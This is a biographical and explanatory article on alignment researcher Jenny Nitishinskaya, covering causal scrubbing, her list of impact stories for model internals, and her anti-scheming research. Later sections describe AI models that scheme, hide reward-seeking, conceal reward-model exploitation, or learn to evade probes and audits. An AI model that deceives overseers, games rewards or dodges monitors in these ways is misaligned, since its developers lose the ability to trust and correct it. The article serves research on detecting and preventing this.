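# Jenny Nitishinskaya: Career and Alignment Research

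## Career from quantitative finance to OpenAI

Jenny Nitishinskaya, who also publishes as Evgenia Nitishinskaya, is a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Around 2022 they worked on interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs, at Redwood Research, a small lab in Berkeley, California. They later joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Their main public works are causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of neural networks (2022), a list of reasons to study the inside of a model (2023), and a study of training AI systems against scheming, which means secretly pursuing misaligned goals (2025). Nitishinskaya wrote the list alone and worked with others on the other two.

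All three relate to the difficulty of judging an AI system by its behavior in tests. A system may do well in tests for reasons that don't hold elsewhere, and a system that schemes would do well on purpose. Some researchers try to get around this by examining the computation inside the system, and others by changing how they train it. Nitishinskaya has worked on both approaches, first at a small independent laboratory and then at OpenAI. Biographical information is scarce, so much of the chronology is inferred from bylines and dates.

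### Alignment, activations and mechanistic interpretability

OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes one part of alignment, which the company calls intent alignment. It involves training models to understand what users are asking for, act on that within safety constraints, verify what they did and report their limitations honestly. This work is needed because a model may learn something other than what its developers intended. Developers train a modern model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing down the rules it follows.

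In a neural network, the type of program that underlies current AI models, those adjustable numbers are the weights. The network combines its input with the weights in layer after layer of arithmetic, and each value it computes on the way is an activation. A researcher with full access to a model can print out every activation for any input, but the numbers have no labels. The researcher can't tell from the printout which of them represents a fact, a plan or a rule of grammar, or whether any single number represents such a thing at all.

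Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the field's aim as finding "intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level details. Some researchers keep the term for work on causal mechanisms, while others apply it to almost any study of a model's internals. Faithfulness is the hard part under either usage. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) examines, among other examples, a small network that checks whether the parentheses in a string balance. It is easy to guess how the network might do this, such as by counting the opening and closing marks, but harder to show that it does it that way. Nitishinskaya worked on this problem at Redwood.

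### Two forms of one name

Nitishinskaya's work appears under both "Jenny" and "Evgenia", so a search for only one name will miss part of it. Nitishinskaya's account on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post and discuss technical work, is "jenny" and displays the name Jenny Nitishinskaya. The byline of the causal scrubbing write-up also has "Jenny". The 2025 paper on scheming lists "Evgenia Nitishinskaya" as an author.

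The forum account shows, beyond the shared surname, that the Jenny of the Redwood work and the Evgenia of the OpenAI paper are the same person. In comments from that account, Nitishinskaya discusses causal scrubbing as a member of the team that used it, writing "we" when she describes the team's habits. The same account is listed as a co-author on the forum post that announced *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Balesni, Schoen and colleagues, 2025).

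### Quantopian's finance lectures, 2015

In 2015 the finance company Quantopian credited several of its teaching notebooks to Evgenia "Jenny" Nitishinskaya. No source found connects this author with the alignment researcher, so the link is inferred from the name. They are probably the same person, because the surname is uncommon and both first names match. The match on the second first name adds less evidence than it seems to, since Jenny is a natural English nickname for Evgenia, whose usual short form in Russian is Zhenya. The lectures teach statistics with worked code, which would suit someone who later moved into machine learning, but also many other people. The account of the rest of her career does not depend on this identification.

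Quantopian was a hedge fund that took its trading strategies from the public. According to QuantRocket, a trading-software company that has since republished Quantopian's lectures, users could develop trading algorithms on its platform and test them on past data, and Quantopian licensed some of them for its own fund. It shut down in 2020 after closing the fund. To get better algorithms from its users, Quantopian developed a free curriculum in quantitative finance, alongside an academic programme with professors at schools including MIT Sloan, Stanford and Harvard. It presented the material at meetups and in webinars as its Summer Lecture Series, the first of which took place at its Boston office. It also released notebooks, which combine explanation with code the reader can run and change.

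The company's announcements give the day and month but not the year. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a user's copy of the notebooks as created on 30 July 2015, which puts the series in the summer of that year.

Nitishinskaya is credited on the notebooks for at least three Quantopian lectures, which cover correlation (with a further notebook on rank correlation), overfitting, and Kalman filters. Quantopian credited the accompanying trading algorithms to David Edwards. The republished versions of the overfitting and Kalman filter notebooks also list Delaney Granizo-Mackenzie, a Quantopian engineer who worked on the platform's use in teaching, as a co-author. The Kalman filter notebook lists a third co-author, Aidan O'Mahony, a user of the platform whose blog supplied one of the examples. The credits don't include Nitishinskaya's job title, so they support the claim that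 she wrote teaching material for a finance company, but not that she had a career as a trader or an analyst.

The Kalman filter lecture gives a fair idea of the work. A Kalman filter estimates the changing state of a system from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual measurement, and corrects its estimate by an amount that depends on how certain the estimate was.

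Nitishinskaya, O'Mahony and Granizo-Mackenzie begin their lecture with a falling ball tracked by an inaccurate camera. They give the filter the law of motion and a deliberately wrong starting guess, and it corrects the guess within a few measurements. They then use the filter to estimate how closely a stock follows the market. The usual measure is the slope β in the equation y ≈ α + βx, where y is the stock's price and x is the level of the market. Fitting one line to three years of Apple's share price against the S&P 500 gives a single slope for the whole period. The filter lets the line change from day to day, and the slope fluctuates a good deal, so a trader who hedged with the single slope would often be using an outdated figure. A moving average requires the analyst to choose how many days to average over. The filter does not, but they acknowledge that the analyst must still set its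 starting assumptions and can fit those too closely to past data.

Nitishinskaya and Granizo-Mackenzie devote a lecture, *Overfitting*, to that last worry. They call a model overfit when it responds too much to noise and quirks in the sample and so misses the process that produced the data. Quantopian grouped the overfitting and Kalman filter material under the title "You Don't Know How Wrong You Are". Causal scrubbing addresses a related question, how far to trust an explanation that seems to fit, but this concern is too common among people with statistical training to establish who wrote the notebooks.

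### Redwood Research

By the time of the next dated work, seven years after the lectures, Nitishinskaya was at Redwood Research. Redwood had introduced itself to the effective altruism community in October 2021, when it invited questions on the community's forum and described itself as a "longtermist research lab focusing on applied AI alignment". Longtermists believe that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal morally, and they often cite AI risk as a reason for concern. Redwood then had ten staff, with Nate Thomas as chief executive and Buck Shlegeris as chief technology officer. Its board consisted of Thomas, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Its applied work involved experiments on real models, and by 2022 a good part of those experiments were in mechanistic interpretability.

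Redwood Research's earlier programme differed from its later work. In late 2026 it listed AI control first among its focus areas, meaning the design of safeguards that hold up even if a model is trying to subvert them.

The evidence for Nitishinskaya's place at Redwood Research is the causal scrubbing write-up. Chan and colleagues attribute the research to "the Redwood Research interpretability team" and list eight authors alphabetically, including Nitishinskaya. Thomas and Shlegeris are also listed, so two of the people who ran the laboratory were directly involved. In the acknowledgements, the team credits Tao Lin with writing the software and Kshitij Sachan with contributing to early versions of the method, but does not specify how the eight divided the rest of the work. The draft dates from the autumn of 2022 at the latest, because it includes an invitation to apply by 8 November to REMIX,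 a Redwood interpretability programme. The team also published the work on the forum as a series of posts, *Causal Scrubbing*.

Nitishinskaya's forum comments are the closest thing to a record of their own contribution to causal scrubbing. In one, they dispute several points in another writer's comparison of causal scrubbing with rival methods. They object that the comparison leaves out how the method chooses its interventions, and they separate the limits they consider fundamental from those that remain only because "no one has gotten around to writing up that extension yet". The comments show a close working knowledge of the method, but they do not show who first thought of what, and the credit for causal scrubbing belongs to the group.

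It is harder to say how long Nitishinskaya stayed at Redwood. In July or August 2023 they ran a session at the Alignment Workshop for AI Researchers and wrote up the material as *Impact stories for model internals*. Nitishinskaya's forum profile confirms the authorship, since it includes a reply posted beneath the write-up about what the attendees had found exciting. In the post, they thank Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, one of the eight authors from Redwood, for feedback, but they don't name an employer. They would be likely to thank a former co-author whether or not the two still worked in the same place.

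### The move to OpenAI

By September 2025 Nitishinskaya was at OpenAI. On 17 September, Balesni and colleagues announced the anti-scheming study in a forum post. The study was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The post lists thirteen names, again including Goldowsky-Dill's, and each organisation also published its own account.

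The move therefore came after the causal scrubbing work of 2022 and before 17 September 2025. The workshop does not narrow this range, since Nitishinskaya could have run the session while working for either employer or neither. A date near the end of the range is less likely, because a study that trains models and then tests them at length takes months, and its authors would normally have been at OpenAI well before it appeared.

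The sources consulted do not include Nitishinskaya's education, route into alignment, exact start date at OpenAI, or current role there.

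## Causal scrubbing: testing explanations of neural networks

In 2022 Nitishinskaya and seven colleagues at Redwood Research set out to measure how well an interpretation of a neural network explains the network's behaviour. Nitishinskaya's co-authors were Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Ryan Greenblatt, Ansh Radhakrishnan, Buck Shlegeris and Nate Thomas. Redwood also credits Tao Lin on the two companion posts that report the experiments in detail.

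Researchers at the time mostly checked an interpretation by ablation, overwriting part of a network's computation. They checked that performance fell when they ablated a part they thought important, or that it didn't when they ablated a part they thought irrelevant. Chan and colleagues pointed out that this is good for finding which parts matter, but not what information each part processes. Researchers also designed each check by hand, and anyone judging the result had to understand both the interpretation and the behaviour in depth. The team wanted a procedure that would derive the checks mechanically from the interpretation. Causal scrubbing does this by swapping every activation that the interpretation implies can be swapped without changing the behaviour, then measuring whether the behaviour stays the same.

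### What counts as a hypothesis

The behaviour to be explained is the average of some function f over a dataset D. Usually f is the model combined with its loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, so the question is why the model's loss is low. A hypothesis about this has three parts, written h = (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph of the model, a diagram in which nodes are computations and arrows show which results feed into which. It must give the same output as f on every input in D.
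- I is a second computational graph, the interpretation, whose steps are meant to be ones a person can understand.
- c is a correspondence that pairs each node of I with its own node of G. Wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have an arrow between their counterparts.

Any node of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant under the hypothesis. The correspondence matches nodes but doesn't specify how their values correspond. For example, it might pair "is the first number greater than 3?" with a certain activation without specifying which activation values mean yes. Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether inputs that get the same answer in I are interchangeable at the matching point in G, which is a weaker claim than a full account of how the network encodes the answers.

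### The toy example

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a small model whose inputs are three numbers and a true-or-false label. The hypothesis is that node A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, node B computes whether the second does, and node D computes whether at least one of them does. Node C and the third number have no role in the behaviour.

Suppose the model is running on (5, 6, 7), and the experimenter wants to bring in activations from (8, 0, 4). Both inputs have the label True.

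| Activation | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | May the experimenter swap it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first number above 3? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: second number above 3? | Yes | No | No |
| D: at least one above 3? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: no role | – | – | Yes, and with any other input too |

The activations at A will probably differ between the two inputs, since 5 and 8 are different numbers. If the hypothesis is right, that difference is irrelevant, and the swap should leave the loss about the same. If A really computed whether the first number exceeds 6, the swap would change its output, and many such swaps would tend to raise the loss. The hypothesis also allows swaps further back in the network. If only the first number matters to A, the second and third numbers that feed into A can come from any input.

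In an ordinary run, every node uses the same input, so all this can't be done at once. Treeification solves this by redrawing G so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The redrawn model gives exactly the original output when all the copies are identical, but the copies can also differ, so that A uses one input while B and C use others.

### The algorithm

The full procedure works backwards from the output:

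1. Draw a reference input at random from D and start at the output node.
2. Find the nodes of G that feed directly into the current node.
3. For each of these that matters under the hypothesis, draw a new input at random from those that agree with the reference on the matching node of I. Make it the reference for that branch and go back to step 2.
4. For those that don't matter, draw one random input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
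5. On reaching an input node, return the current reference. Then compute forwards to get the output.
6. Repeat for many starting inputs and average the results. This average is the scrubbed expectation, which the experimenter compares with the model's original average.

In the toy example, suppose the starting input is (5, 6, 7) and the draw for D is (8, 0, 4). That draw becomes the reference for this branch, so the input drawn for A must have a first number above 3, and the input drawn for B must have a second number of 3 or less. These two inputs can differ, and the model runs on a mixture that shares with the original input only what the hypothesis requires.

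The unimportant nodes feeding into the same node share a single random draw. Otherwise the result would depend on how finely the researcher had divided G, for example whether a layer appeared as one node or several.

### Why the team resampled

Resampling ablation replaces an activation with its value on another input from the dataset. The more common choices were zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average over the dataset. The Redwood Research team argued that neither matches what researchers usually mean when they call a component unimportant. They mean that the component carries no task-relevant information about the current input, not that the network would work with the component deleted. Resampling keeps the activation's usual spread of values and breaks only its connection to the current input.

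Zero and mean ablation can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which may raise or lower its performance. They also remove variation, which can hide a component's importance. The team gave the example of a model trained with dropout, a technique that randomly sets parts of the network to zero. Such a model might learn to use a backup whenever the output of one of its modules is zero. Setting that module to zero would trigger the backup and make the module look useless. Replacing its activation with one from another input would mislead the model and reveal that it had been relying on the module.

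### The parenthesis checker

The team first tried the method on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. This one classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers, each with two attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence. Heads are numbered by layer and by position within the layer, starting from zero. Earlier, less systematic work had given the team an explanation of how the model does the task, which they split into three claims.

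- Claim 1: three heads pass the important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing marks and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never goes negative.
- Claim 2: heads 1.0 and 2.0 get what they need from the first parenthesis position, where head 0.0 has written the overall proportion of opening marks.
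- Claim 3: head 2.1 reads every position and depends on whether the nesting depth is negative there, counting from right to left.

The team scored each hypothesis by "performance recovered":

performance recovered = 100% × (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model, the loss of the intact model, was 0.0003. L_shuffled, the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels, was 4.30. L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and one unrelated to how the model works should score about 0%.

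| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. The combined hypothesis mixes up to 51 different inputs in one run, 42 of them feeding into head 2.1. The team concluded that their account was reasonably accurate but missed some pathways or described some features imperfectly.

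Readers can easily overestimate the result from these percentages. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model that recovered 72% had a much worse loss of 1.22. The team later acknowledged that they should probably have reported this comparison. They defended the result by arguing that the scrubbed model was overconfident, and they expected simple recalibration to bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

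A mistaken claim could also get a high score. An earlier version of claim 1 left out the check on the opening mark and still recovered 88%. The team noted that they could not have known from this figure alone that anything was missing.

### Induction heads

The second experiment tested a well-known explanation of how language models continue repeated text. If a passage contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, a model often predicts B. (A token is a word or part of a word.) In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token that came before it. At the second A, an induction head in the next layer attends to a position marked "after A" and copies the token there.

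In the companion post *Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads*, the team tested this on a two-layer language model with eight heads per layer. They used web text that stopped at tokens where such copying often helps. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they ran the induction heads on an unrelated passage. The percentages for this experiment are the share of that 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers, so they are not comparable with the parenthesis scores, which start from shuffled labels.

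An attention head forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from wherever the two match. The standard account specifies where the query, key and value each get their information. Its claims recovered 90% for the value, 79% for the key and 51% for the query when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together.

The team then loosened the hypothesis in stages. Allowing for first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens raised the score to 62%. Letting queries and keys draw on the last three tokens, so that the head could match a short phrase, raised it to 76%. Some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, and leaving these and the previous-token head untouched raised the score to 91%. But this made the hypothesis vaguer, since it no longer explained what those heads do. The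 team preferred a final version that scored 86% and treated the heads that attend to earlier copies as if they attended only to the current token.

This is the more informative of the two experiments, because it counted against a widely accepted explanation and indicated where to look for a better one. Later work on a larger language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, suggests the same thing. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, studied five of the model's induction heads. When a token had been followed by different tokens at different points in the text, the heads generally used the context before it to pick the right continuation.

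### Causal abstraction and Nitishinskaya's comments

Researchers had already used the swap at the centre of causal scrubbing. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes work from 2020 that used an early version of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a complicated one. Researchers developed the theory's foundations for neural networks in 2021 and 2022. Its basic operation, the interchange intervention, is the same as resampling ablation. Redwood added the recursive rule for making all the permitted swaps together, which gives a single score for a whole explanation. Geiger and colleagues now treat causal scrubbing as one of several methods that causal abstraction covers.

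Nitishinskaya's forum comments respond to *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023), which shows that each method accepts some hypotheses that others reject. Garriga-Alonso was also one of causal scrubbing's eight authors at Redwood. In Geiger's method, the experimenter makes matching swaps in the model and the interpretation, then checks that both outputs change in the same way. In causal scrubbing, the experimenter makes only swaps that leave every value in the interpretation unchanged, then checks that the model's average output stays the same. An interpretation that carries the whole input through every node therefore always passes causal scrubbing, because it permits no swaps.

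Jenner and colleagues wrote that causal scrubbing is stricter than its rivals only in using treeification, which lets it mix more inputs in a single run. Nitishinskaya saw treeification as making the method "just more expressive". With separate copies of the input, a researcher can state a hypothesis such as "head 0 in layer 0 matters only to head 5 in layer 1". Without them, a swap at the layer 0 head would affect everything downstream. The two views are compatible, because more mixing gives a fixed hypothesis more chances to fail, while treeification also lets researchers state hypotheses that they otherwise couldn't.

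Nitishinskaya objected that the comparison left out how causal scrubbing chooses its interventions. These interventions must preserve the distribution of inputs to each node of the interpretation. The team proved that their algorithm samples as randomly as this rule allows.

Their disagreement about rewriting the graph is harder to settle. Causal scrubbing lets researchers rewrite a model's graph in any form that computes the same function. Nitishinskaya defended this, arguing that there is no reason to think attention heads are the right unit of analysis. The team often split a head's output into an estimate plus an error term, for example. One reply was that a hypothesis about a freely rewritten model no longer makes precise claims about the original computation. Nitishinskaya answered that the team didn't think of the graph as "an object we inherently care about", but agreed that some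 applications might need limits on rewriting. The objection has force, and Chan and colleagues had themselves called free rewriting one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach in their 2022 draft.

### False explanations that pass

The team listed several other weaknesses. The method permits a swap only when two inputs agree exactly, which suits yes-or-no features better than continuous ones. It can use only inputs in the dataset, so a very specific hypothesis may leave no second input that qualifies. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other.

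Causal scrubbing can also pass an explanation that is wrong or incomplete. Drawing inputs separately sometimes removes noise that would have hurt the model's performance. In one test of head 2.1 in the parenthesis checker, splitting its input into separately drawn parts raised the score from 77% to 84%, a gain the team judged unjustified. To fix this, they proposed an adversary who could make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changed the result most.

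In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 (a forum username) and colleagues (2023) used Redwood's software to look for such failures. They built small artificial graphs whose workings they knew, so they could tell whether a hypothesis was true. The method did well on a graph that adds four digits in a set order. They tested all 24 possible orderings as hypotheses, and those that misdescribed more of the computation had worse loss.

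Scheurer and colleagues then found false hypotheses with perfect scores. In one example, the graph adds up a list of numbers but mistakenly adds 2 to the total. The last number is always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the graph ignores it. When scrubbing replaces that number with a random one, the error drops to 0 a quarter of the time, rises to 4 a quarter of the time, and otherwise stays at 2. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. They recommended looking at the loss on individual inputs, where these changes would show up. They also warned that the risk is greatest when the model performs poorly. The parenthesis checker was almost perfect on its test strings, so this failure is less of a worry there.

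In the comments on that post, a defender of the method argued that it computes a prediction implied by the hypothesis, and that a false hypothesis can imply true predictions. On this view, a low score is strong evidence against an explanation, while a high score is weaker evidence for it.

### What became of the method

The team had expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of their future interpretability work. Within months, one of them wrote in the comments on the Redwood Research post that they no longer knew what the scores meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. With much lower scores, they couldn't tell whether an explanation was good enough to use in alignment or too incomplete to be useful.

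Shlegeris went further in a later review on the same page, speaking only for himself. He still thought the metric was the most reasonable one available, but he considered the paper's main contribution to be "negative results about interpretability". Those results led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later, and he was glad they did. He believed nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy scale, and he doubted anyone would. "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations," he wrote. He recommended judging work on model internals by whether it helps with some practical task.

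He also thought the paper had had little influence, partly because the method is a nuisance to implement and makes people's explanations look bad. Others on the page partly disagreed. One commenter had used it to check an explanation of a model that does modular arithmetic, which held up quite well. Another, who had helped develop ACDC, a method that automatically searches for the parts of a model responsible for a task, wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired it.

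Shlegeris's complaint that the field paid little attention to checking its explanations had some support. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to several published circuits, the subsets of a network that researchers had held responsible for particular behaviours. Removing 20% of the connections from two of them made little difference, so those two were larger than they needed to be.

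Researchers still use simple ablation. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2025), ablated a small share of the induction heads in two larger language models. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to near the level of random guessing. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it does not show what information they use, which causal scrubbing was meant to test.

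Causal scrubbing remains one of several tests. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, an undated guide with accompanying software, lists it alongside activation patching, in which a researcher restores one activation in a run on a corrupted prompt and measures how much of the normal output returns. According to the guide, the activation-patching score depends on the type of ablation and the choice of prompts, and a high score doesn't show that a component is sufficient for the behaviour.

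## Reasons to study the inside of a model

Shlegeris's advice to judge work on model internals by its practical use leaves open what that use might be. Nitishinskaya collected eleven possible answers in *Impact stories for model internals*, which they posted on 25 September 2023. The post is the fullest public statement under their name alone, but Nitishinskaya writes that they are endorsing neither the individual items nor model internals research in general, and that the ideas come from many people.

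The post grew out of their workshop session that summer. Many attendees were already keen on model internals, and Nitishinskaya wanted an exercise to help them work out what they were aiming for and why. Attendees picked the impact stories (accounts of how a line of research would make AI safer) that excited them most. For a few of these, the group discussed what success would look like and how the idea might fail. The inspiration was a list of 19 arguments, *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), by Neel Nanda, then at the AI company Anthropic.

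Nitishinskaya uses the term "model internals" for a model's activations and weights, rather than "interpretability", because the latter suggests that a person interprets them. Some uses of internals don't require this. For example, a program might learn to recognise the activations that tend to come before a false answer, and it would be useful even if nobody could explain what it was detecting.

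### Three questions about any impact story

Nitishinskaya proposes asking the following:

- How much human understanding does it need? Finding out whether a model plans ahead probably needs a good deal. Finding adversarial examples, inputs that make a model misbehave, may need none.
- How rigorous or complete must the work be? Completeness means the share of the model that researchers can explain, which is close to what the Redwood team tried to measure with causal scrubbing.
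- Are internals essential? Developers can change a model's behaviour by editing its internals, but also by prompting it or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples.

The third question is easy to neglect. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to show that their methods beat such standard alternatives. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

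An auditor checking a model for a hidden dangerous capability, such as knowledge of biological weapons, could search its internals directly. This requires some human understanding, because the auditor has to know what the capability looks like inside a model. Nitishinskaya suggests that researchers might gain this understanding from models they built themselves, by learning to recognise a pattern that they then look for in the model under audit.

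An audit needs more rigour to rule out a capability than to find one. A crude method is good enough if it finds the capability, since the auditor can confirm the finding by getting the model to use it. If the auditor finds nothing, the capability may be absent or the search may have missed it. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the capability is there. If the search would detect it half the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to one in nine. If the search would detect it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to one in 81. The auditor rarely knows the detection rate, so can't do this calculation with any confidence. Nitishinskaya accordingly writes that ruling a danger out takes either extreme thoroughness or enough rigour to put a useful bound on its likelihood.

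Developers could test for a capability without studying the model's internals, by fine-tuning the model to show the capability and measuring how well it does. Nitishinskaya suggests this test for manipulation.

### From oversight to anomaly detection

Four of the eleven stories are about supervising or checking a model: scalable oversight, eliciting latent knowledge, auditing and mechanistic anomaly detection. Two are about finding a model's weaknesses, either by constructing real adversarial examples or, when nobody can, by describing a situation in which the model would plausibly behave badly. Two are about changing a model, either by editing its internals or by training it to be more transparent in the hope that it learns better behaviour. The last three are about what people learn: a better science of AI, better communication of its risks, and "microscope AI", in which people work out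 how a model does a task and then do it without the model.

The four checking stories overlap, so an example may help. A company might train a model to write programs too long for people to check in full.

Scalable oversight means supervising a model on work that people find hard to judge. For example, graders, whether people or other models, might reward code that looks good but isn't, and the model would learn to write more of it. If the model's internals are easier to evaluate than the finished code, the graders could use them to set better rewards. Information about the internals could go directly into the training score or just be available for graders to consult.

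Suppose, though, that the model has detected a flaw in its code that no grader could find. The company can't simply train it to report such flaws, because the graders couldn't tell a true report from a false one. Eliciting latent knowledge is the attempt to find out what the model knows despite this. Nitishinskaya distinguishes it from oversight in three ways. It has to reveal something the overseer couldn't have found otherwise, whereas oversight improves even if the overseer only gets faster. It covers only what the model knows. And researchers often want it to work in the worst case, not just to do better than existing methods. It may still require little understanding of the network. If researchers find two places in the network that could both represent the flaw, it might help to know which comes earlier in the computation, because the model's own estimate would presumably come before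 a guess about what people want to hear.

An audit examines what kind of model the company has, rather than the information it has about one piece of code. A model may do well on every training example and still have learned the wrong thing, such as to behave differently once it is in use. An auditor who discovered this could reject the model or have the part responsible removed. Nitishinskaya thinks internals may be especially helpful for audits because they could reveal a property before it has much effect on behaviour, and because a model might be hiding something.

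Mechanistic anomaly detection applies to one output at a time. The company wants to know whether the model produced a particular piece of code "for the normal reason". Nitishinskaya's example is a model that usually tries to answer honestly but on one occasion picks the answer it thinks people will like. A detector would flag the computation as unusual, without identifying the new reason, so that someone could look into it before acting on the answer. Unlike an auditor, who needs some idea of what to look for, a detector needs only examples of normal operation. Checking for unusual inputs and outputs instead would miss a change in the computation that shows up in neither, and might flag something new but harmless.

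*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a 2025 study, shows how to build an anomaly detector. The researchers ran a model on data they trusted, recorded its activations and used them to train a detector on what was normal. But if the model was already answering for the wrong reason on the trusted data, the detector would learn to treat that reason as normal.

### Deception, and whether to audit or train

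Nitishinskaya argues that looking inside a model gives an overseer more information for detecting deception. A deceptive model only has to make its outputs look good if the overseer tests just its behaviour, but its activations have to look innocent too if the overseer can see them. Nitishinskaya adds that a powerful enough model might manage this, though it would need much more advanced capabilities. They also suggest that methods based on internals may fail in different cases from other methods, so one could catch what another misses. They don't claim that these advantages hold in practice for the applications they know of. The argument also depends on the overseer being able to use the extra information, which is the hard part.

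If the overseer can inspect the inside of a model, they can either audit the finished model or use the tools during training. Nanda reported that a small group who rated his 19 arguments disagreed about this. Auditing a trained model came third, and he called it the most controversial of the highly rated arguments.

Nanda favoured using an interpretability tool to audit models rather than to train them. A model normally gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even a skilled deceiver might not know how to hide them. He compared this to sophisticated aliens reading his mind, and said he would have no clue how to think deceptive thoughts they couldn't detect. Using the tool in training removes this advantage, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and a model can raise it by representing deception in a form the tool misses.

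Others in the group thought a model might learn to avoid deceptive thoughts when it acted, for example by following plans it had prepared earlier. An audit could then come too late. They hoped that using the tool in training would stop a skilled deceiver from developing. Such a model could fool the tool, but it would first have to be an unskilled deceiver, and the tool would catch it then.

A commenter under the list raised a more practical objection to audits. If an audit finds a model safe, the developer could have released it without the audit. If the audit finds it dangerous, the developer holds it back, but a less careful developer releases another. The commenter concluded that an audit helps only if it persuades others to wait or gives researchers time to find a fix. A year later, the commenter thought this understated the value of audits, because rivals may feel less pressure to race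 a company if they know it audits its models deeply.

Nitishinskaya included both uses in the 2023 list without choosing between them. Their later work gives some support to Nanda's worry. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) warns that training against probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from activations, may make a model better at avoiding detection. Developers would then need another trusted measure to tell whether the problem had gone or had only become harder to see. One compromise is to audit a model repeatedly during training without feeding the results into its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, including Nitishinskaya, 2026) recommends such audits for models that behave well only because they expect a reward. But if developers keep changing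 the training until the audit finds no problem, they could end up selecting for models that fool it.

### What the attendees preferred

Nitishinskaya had assumed that people in AI safety were mainly interested in auditing, eliciting latent knowledge and scalable oversight. Before the workshop, the few people who volunteered feedback each had a different favourite: scientific understanding, model editing and auditing. At the session, attendees were most excited about auditing, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), mechanistic anomaly detection, eliciting latent knowledge and general scientific understanding.

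The interest in anomaly detection and latent knowledge surprised Nitishinskaya, who had expected more scepticism. They guessed that both topics might appeal aesthetically to a slightly more academic audience. They also pointed out that the attendees had chosen to come to this session, and that the earlier volunteers probably leaned towards people who liked its title. The preferences are therefore weak evidence of what the wider field thought in 2023.

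### Audits of model internals in 2026

Auditing has made the most progress on models in which researchers planted the problem themselves. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a tool they built at Anthropic that turns activations into English. One copy of a model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They trained the two copies together to make the rebuilt activation match the original, so a description scores well only if it carries information about the activation.

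They tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One symptom was that it tended to put chocolate in recipes. AI agents using the tool could trace the behaviour to its root cause without seeing any training data, something the team had not reliably seen agents do with earlier tools. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks the agents found, and a version of the tool trained on a later layer didn't pick up the root cause.

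The team also borrowed a toy setting from Nitishinskaya and Schoen (2026), *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, in a prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference to adjust the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. This result is better evidence than a plausible description alone. However, the original behaviour was brittle and didn't seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

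The descriptions often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for recurring themes and checking any conclusion by other means. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript.

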